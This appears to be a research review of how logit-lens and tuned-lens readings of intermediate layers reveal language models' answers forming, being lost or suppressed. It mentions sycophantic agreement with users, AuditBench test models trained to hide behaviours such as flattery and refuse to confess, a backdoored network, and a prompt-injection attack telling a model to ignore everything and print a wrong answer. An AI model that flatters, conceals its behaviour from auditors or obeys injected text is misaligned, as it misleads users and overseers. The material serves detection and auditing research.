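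Evidence from smaller models doesn't show a trend with size, and it doesn't extend to 70 billion parameters. Halawi and colleagues found that stopping early helped in Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Among their three main models, the 6-billion-parameter model gained far more than those with 1.5 and 20 billion. The letter-counting results were similar at 2 to 3 billion parameters and at 7 to 9 billion.

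Model family is as good an explanation as size, since each of Pandey's three models comes from a different family. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B, which has about a ninth of the parameters of the 70B model, also formed no early preference for the correct answer. This suggests that the cause is something about Llama models rather than size, although the tasks were different. Pandey's wider study includes Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion. Applying the lens to all five would help to separate the effects of size and family.

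The readout could also produce a peak. Subtracting one group from the other cancels a constant bias in the lens, but not the effect of the lens's normalisation. If a middle layer writes an answer into the stream and later layers double the stream's length with unrelated content, the answer's share of the normalised vector halves. The difference between the groups then halves too, even though no component opposes the answer.

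A lens fitted to each model would make the comparison fairer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) trained tuned lenses for three models to track the margin between the unbiased and the sycophantic answer. It trained them on general text, so they had little opportunity to learn how sycophantic prompts usually end. With such a lens, a researcher could count the trials in which the correct answer leads at an earlier layer but the model ends up agreeing with the user. That count, which Pandey's averages can't provide, is needed to decide whether large models lose fewer correct answers.

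### A word the model should drop

A late reversal can also be what the user asked for. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts, each with an obvious one-word answer, and told it not to use that word. For example, it had to complete "The capital of France is" without writing "Paris".

The model broke the rule more often when the word was more tempting. If $P_0$ is the probability of the forbidden word without the instruction, the chance of a violation is roughly

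$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)}}$$

This gives 5% for a word the model would hardly ever have used and 45% for one it would have used every time. Individual prompts varied widely around the curve.

Rana then tracked the word's probability with the logit lens. It stayed near zero through layer 21 of the network's 28 layers, which are numbered from 0 to 27. After that, the probability kept rising when the model disobeyed, but when the model obeyed, it rose only until about layer 25 and then fell. The table shows the average final probability of the word's first token for the most tempting words.

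| Outcome with the instruction | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The model obeys | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| The model uses the word | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Part of this contrast arises because Rana sorted the prompts by whether the final answer contained the word. But the sorting doesn't explain why the probability first rises on the prompts where the model follows the instruction. On those prompts, the network moves toward the obvious answer and then away from it in the last few layers.

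Activation patching supports this account. Rana replaced the residual stream at the answer position with the one from the run without the instruction, one layer at a time. Replacements before layer 18 changed almost nothing. On prompts where the model had obeyed, the replacement at layer 26 raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24. The replacement at layer 27 raised it by 0.38, but this result is uninformative because patching the last layer substitutes the other run's output.

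On prompts where the model had disobeyed, the same replacement lowered the word's probability, by up to 0.15 at layer 24. In those cases the instruction had made the word more likely, perhaps because it contains the word. Across all prompts, the instruction raised the word's final probability in 27% of the cases where the model disobeyed and 13% of the cases where it obeyed.

At the last layer, the MLP pushed towards the tempting words in both groups, by 9.7 logits when the model obeyed and 12.4 when it didn't. Attention pushed against them, by 1.2 and 0.8 logits respectively. Late attention is therefore not always harmful. It was harmful in the false-example experiments with GPT-J, where removing it helped, but here it pushed towards what the user wanted.

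An error in the readout can also easily distort a late reversal. The first version of Rana's paper applied the final normalisation twice at the last layer, which is where the two groups of trajectories separate. The corrected version checks for every prompt that the logit lens at the last layer reproduces the model's real output. Any study that uses the logit lens can include this check.

Whether the model loses a correct answer in this experiment depends on what counts as correct. "Paris" answers the question but violates the instruction. A researcher who scored each layer against "Paris" would count cases where the model followed the instruction as lost answers. Anyone who treated the prediction at layer 25 as the model's answer would sometimes get the word the user had ruled out.

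## What a reader of layers may conclude

Researchers use intermediate predictions to track how a network arrives at its answer, to stop its computation early, and to look for errors or information that the output doesn't reveal. The same sequence of predictions can be useful for one of these purposes and nearly useless for another.

### A trajectory as a changing belief

The betting argument that Belrose and colleagues use against the logit lens comes from the theory of rational belief. Suppose the lens gives the word "the" an average probability of 10% at layer 10, while the final output gives it 4%. Anyone who believed layer 10 would pay 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the next word is "the". If the final output is right on average, a bettor who sells such tickets pays out 4 cents on each and keeps 6, without reading any of the text. A believer who could foresee the drop from 10% to 4%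 should have made it already. If $p_l$ is the probability of an answer at layer $l$, and $\mathbb{E}_l$ is the average over what may happen next given everything known at that layer, a rational belief satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_l[p_{l+1}] = p_l$$

All the layers work on the same text, so later layers add computation rather than new evidence about the world. The argument still holds, because a predictable drop is an error the earlier layer could have corrected.

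Belrose and colleagues compare averages over a whole dataset, which tests a weaker condition. A lens could meet it and still give "the" too much probability after some words and too little after others. The tuned lens nearly meets it, but its training penalises bias, so this result is not evidence that the network itself encodes such beliefs.

The condition rules out predictable changes but allows large unpredictable ones. Suppose that on 100 inputs a layer gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. Later layers raise A to 0.9 on 50 of these inputs and lower it to 0.3 on the other 50. The average is still 0.6, so a bettor could not profit by predicting the change. If all these probabilities are accurate, the change to B is right on 35 inputs and wrong on 15. The network loses those 15 correct answers, but its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. Even an ideal reasoner loses some correct answers,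 so a lost answer alone does not show a fault. Kaya and colleagues' backdoored network fails this standard because its later layers overturned confident answers that were mostly right.

The usefulness of a middle-layer prediction depends on how the network reaches its answer. If the network refines its answer smoothly, the prediction approximates the final output, with an error that a researcher can measure on similar inputs. If the network commits abruptly, a prediction from before the deciding layer is a poor guide to the final output, and a weak or unstable top candidate there is not a tentative answer. If the network revises its answer, the prediction may show a candidate that the network later rejects, for good or bad reasons.

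Newer models can't be assumed to follow the pattern of older ones. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar each layer's vectors and logits are to the last layer's. In Llama-2-7B, similarity rose fairly early and smoothly. In Llama-3-8B and the Qwen models, it stayed low through most of the network and rose sharply near the end. The pattern also changed during the training of Pythia-12B, where similarity at first grew almost linearly with depth, but by the end of training had a low plateau across the middle layers. These measurements compare vectors directly or use the model's own output head, so the late rise may partly be a change in the vectors' format. Either way, a raw logit-lens reading from the middle of a newer model is a poor substitute for its output.

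### Stopping early when answers have settled

Early exit uses a trajectory to save computation. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, developed it for models that generate text. After each layer, the model computes a confidence score $c_l$ and outputs that layer's top token if

$$c_l \geq \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is a threshold. One score is the gap between the two highest probabilities. If they are 0.90 and 0.04, the gap is 0.86, and the model stops at a threshold of 0.8. Another is the similarity between the vectors at successive layers, and a third comes from a small classifier that predicts whether the current top token will match the final one.

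When answers settle early, a model can skip much of its computation. Schuster and colleagues tested an oracle, a rule that is given the final answer in advance and stops at the first layer whose prediction matches it. On news summaries, an 8-layer model with this rule used an average of 1.53 layers per token, and its summaries scored almost as well as those made with all 8 layers (38.24 against 38.32 on a measure of overlap with human-written summaries). Their practical rules, which work without the final answer, made generation up to three times faster.

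Wei and colleagues found that stopping early saves much less computation in recent models. They stopped at the first layer whose logits were similar enough to the final layer's, with the threshold set to keep the accuracy loss within about 5 points. On MMLU exam questions, this skipped 4.69% of the layers in Llama-2-7B, 0.18% in Llama-3-8B and 0.10% in Qwen3-8B. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was an exception at 7.26%. Wei and colleagues call these figures upper bounds, but a rule that required only the top token to match could stop earlier. Schuster and colleagues also trained their model to predict from every layer, which makes early answers more usable.

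A layer's confidence in an answer indicates how likely the answer is to change in later layers, but not whether the change would be an improvement. Suppose that on two questions a layer gives A a probability of 0.85 and the final output is B. Stopping at that layer gives the right answer on the first question, where A is correct, and the wrong answer on the second, where B is correct. A stopping rule based on confidence can't distinguish the two cases, because the probability is the same in both. Finding out which case is more common at a given threshold requires labelled examples, and even then the result is an average that doesn't establish whether stopping would be right on the next question.

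The usual target for early exit makes this worse. Schuster and colleagues mainly tune the threshold so that the shortened computation gives nearly the same text as the full one. By that standard, exiting early with a correct answer that later layers would have lost counts as an error. They also offer a version that compares both outputs with reference answers, but Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* that this version counts every improvement as zero.

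### Early exit with harmful context

Wynn and colleagues instead use early exit to protect against false examples. These do part of their damage in late layers, so stopping earlier may avoid some of it. The method stops at the first layer in the second half of the network that gives some answer a probability of at least $\lambda$. It excludes the first half because early layers often gave wrong answers a high probability. If no layer reaches the threshold, the system answers the question without the user's context.

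The comparison is with the same model's answer to the bare question. If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the loss is

$$\ell_c = \ell(\text{answer with context and early exit}) - \ell(\text{answer without context})$$

The loss is 1 when the context makes a correct answer wrong and −1 when it corrects a wrong one. The method uses labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps the average loss below a chosen tolerance with high probability.

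They tested four Llama models on eight classification tasks, using prompts that mixed correct and false examples. The prompts replaced the usual labels with arbitrary words, such as "river" for world news, and stated what each word meant. A false example therefore contradicted an explicit instruction. This removes most of the doubt about what the user wanted, whereas in Halawi and colleagues' prompts the user might have wanted the model to copy the reversed labels.

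The average loss stayed within the tolerance on every task. On some tasks, a suitable threshold kept at least 95% of the accuracy gained from correct examples and still beat the full model on false ones. On the others, stronger protection against false examples meant losing more of the benefit of correct ones. Schuster and colleagues count improvements as zero, which gives more protection but uses more computation and loses more of that benefit. At a tolerance of 5 percentage points, Wynn and colleagues' version ran 53% fewer layers than this stricter one.

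The guarantee also covers only the average over helpful and harmful prompts. Suppose half the prompts are helpful and raise accuracy by 20 points over the bare question, and the other half are harmful and lower it by 25. The average loss is 2.5 points, which is within a tolerance of 5, although users with harmful prompts are much worse off than with no context. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee anything for harmful prompts alone.

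The system rarely uses the fallback, but uses it more often when the passage is misleading. On questions about short passages, it discarded 3.0% of misleading passages and 0.9% of helpful ones, so it still relied on 97% of the misleading ones. A user can conclude only that, for prompts drawn from the same mixture, the system does on average at most slightly worse than it would by ignoring the context. This conclusion is useful, and it holds whether or not any middle layer had the right answer.

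### Detecting attacks and errors

A whole trajectory may be informative even when no single reading is. Belrose and colleagues tested this on prompt injection, an attack in which hostile text in the prompt overrides the user's instructions. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions, with and without a message telling it to ignore everything else and print a particular wrong answer. They used the tuned lens to get the log-probability of each option at each layer, then used a standard outlier detector, fitted only to normal prompts, to score how unusual each trajectory was.

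The table shows results for five of the nine tasks. AUROC is the chance that a random attacked prompt looks more unusual than a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. The one-layer detector measures how far the activations at a single middle layer are from their usual values, without using predictions.

| Task | Accuracy, normal → attacked | Trajectory detector | One-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
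| BoolQ | 67% → 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 83% → 49% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44% → 25% | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 73% → 32% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| SciQ | 96% → 63% | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The trajectory detector was almost perfect on five of the nine tasks but clearly beat the one-layer detector only on ARC-Challenge. So the attack leaves a strong trace, but one layer is usually enough to detect it. The experiment does not show that the detector recognises hostility, because all the attacks used the same wording, and a harmless message of the same form might look just as unusual. A reader may conclude from an alarm only that the prompt is unlike the normal ones, which is a reason to inspect it.

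Later work addresses ordinary mistakes. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using features such as the rank and probability of the chosen token at each layer. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, classifiers using logit-lens features were 73% to 78% accurate across six models. The gain over always guessing the more common outcome was large for Llama-2-13B (78% against 59%) but small for Gemma-2-9B (77% against 74%). The confidence that Llama-3-8B stated after answering predicted correctness about as well as the classifier did (79% against 78%). The tuned lens was no better than the logit lens.

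A classifier of this kind can justify checking an answer or looking up a source. Like Kaya and colleagues' confusion score for image networks, it doesn't identify the right answer or show that an earlier layer had it.

### Disagreement as a lead for auditors

An auditor may also want to know what a model has learned to conceal. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring one country's interests. They trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model using various tools and made ten guesses about its behaviour.

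One tool applied the logit lens at layer 50 of an 80-layer Llama model and kept only the positions in the text where the KL divergence between that layer's prediction and the final output exceeded 12. This is an extreme disagreement. When the final output puts nearly all its probability on one token, a divergence of 12 measured from that output means that layer 50 gave the token a probability of at most about 1 in 4,000. Sheshadri and colleagues tried thresholds from 1 to 15 on a subset of the models, and 12 most often produced strong evidence of the hidden behaviour. Lower thresholds kept positions where the two predictions were too similar, and higher ones removed too many informative positions.

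The filter makes sense if the middle layer contains something that later layers suppress. But the logit lens's bias and a change of format between layers also produce large disagreements, so the filter may select the positions where the lens works worst.

In the full test, the logit lens gave the investigator little benefit on any type of model. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using activations, by having a second model write many varied text openings for the test model to continue. Part of the problem was the investigator, which sometimes had relevant evidence from a tool but failed to form the right hypothesis from it. A disagreement between layers can therefore suggest a question to ask the model, but it isn't evidence of concealment until the model's behaviour confirms it.

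### Knowledge that the output does not show

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested directly whether models have factual knowledge that they don't express. They collected 1,000 sampled answers to each of about 1,700 questions, on matters such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle, and added the true answer if it was missing. For a scoring method $S$, they define a model's knowledge of a question as the share of pairs in which a correct answer $a$ scores above an incorrect one $\tilde a$:

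$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(a) > S(\tilde a)\big]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of such pairs, and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Knowledge is hidden if a score computed from the activations gives a higher $K$ than any score computed from the output probabilities. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

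One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers were correct, which gives eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Gemma-2-9B's probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, and "BMW" had by far the highest probability. When the researchers asked the model whether each answer was true, the probability of "True" ranked five pairs correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly. Over all the questions, the probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B. In 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every incorrect one, even though the model had produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

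These are not lost answers, because the researchers supplied the true answer and the probe only had to rank it above the other candidates. The true answer need not have led at any layer. Some of the 7.2% is also luck, since one candidate always comes first. A good baseline would be to add a wrong answer that the model never produced, such as the right answer to another question of the same kind, and count how often the probe ranks it first.

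Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that much apparently hidden knowledge is already in the output. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe trained on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The gap between the model's "yes" and "no" logits achieved an AUROC of 0.89 without any training, because the "yes" logit was always higher but usually by more when the conclusion was valid. Counting an answer as "yes" only when that gap exceeded about 2.9, instead of zero, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the logits was only 0.008.

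Some of the probe's success also did not depend on logic. When Villuri and colleagues replaced a problem's premises with those of a different problem, the probe still scored 0.83, because false conclusions often sounded less plausible even without their premises.

A shifted threshold can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, since adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking and $K$ unchanged. Their comparison may still understate what the output contains. In the Volvo example, the probability of "True" was 0.980 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group", and $K$ counts a tie as a failure. The gap between the logits for "True" and "False" might have separated the two answers. Their result supports the claim that a trained probe can use information in the activations to rank answers better than the tested output scores do. It doesn't show that the model selected the right answer internally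 and then didn't output it.

### Checking a claimed lost answer

Suppose a 40-layer language model answers 500 history questions with four options each. Every prompt ends with a note in which a teacher recommends a wrong option. The model gets 250 questions right. On 80 of its 250 errors, the logit lens ranks the right option highest at layer 28, and a researcher claims that the model had the right answer in those 80 cases and lost it. The researcher chose layer 28 using other questions, so the count isn't inflated by picking the best of 40 layers.

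A second readout guards against errors in the first lens. A tuned lens trained on general text is more likely to miss lost answers than to show false ones. It also ranks the right option first in 60 of the 80 cases, and the other 20 are doubtful.

**A chance baseline** estimates how often the right option would lead by luck. On every error, two options are neither right nor the model's final answer. If the lead at layer 28 were unrelated to the truth, each of these options would lead about as often as the right one. By the same two-lens standard, they lead on an average of 25 errors each, 35 fewer than the right option.

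A matched control prompt isolates the effect of the teacher's recommendation. The researcher replaces the note with one of the same length in which the teacher recommends nothing, then repeats the count on all 500 questions. The excess falls to 5, so the recommendation accounts for about 30 lost answers, and the model would have lost the rest without it.

Patching the last layer wouldn't show whether the late layers caused the errors, so the researcher leaves everything up to layer 28 unchanged and blocks attention in later layers from reading the note. The model then chooses the right option on 40 of the 60 questions, compared with 6 when the researcher hides an equally long stretch of other text. Hiding the note doesn't help with every kind of error, since it helps only 10% of the time when the model's final answer already led at layer 28.

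The researcher can now say that on roughly 30 of the 500 questions, the right option led at layer 28 and later layers displaced it because of the note, but can't tell from the counts which 30. The counts also don't show that layer 28 gives better answers than the final layer. If the logit lens at layer 28 is wrong on 90 of the 250 questions that the model gets right, switching to it would gain 80 correct answers and lose 90.
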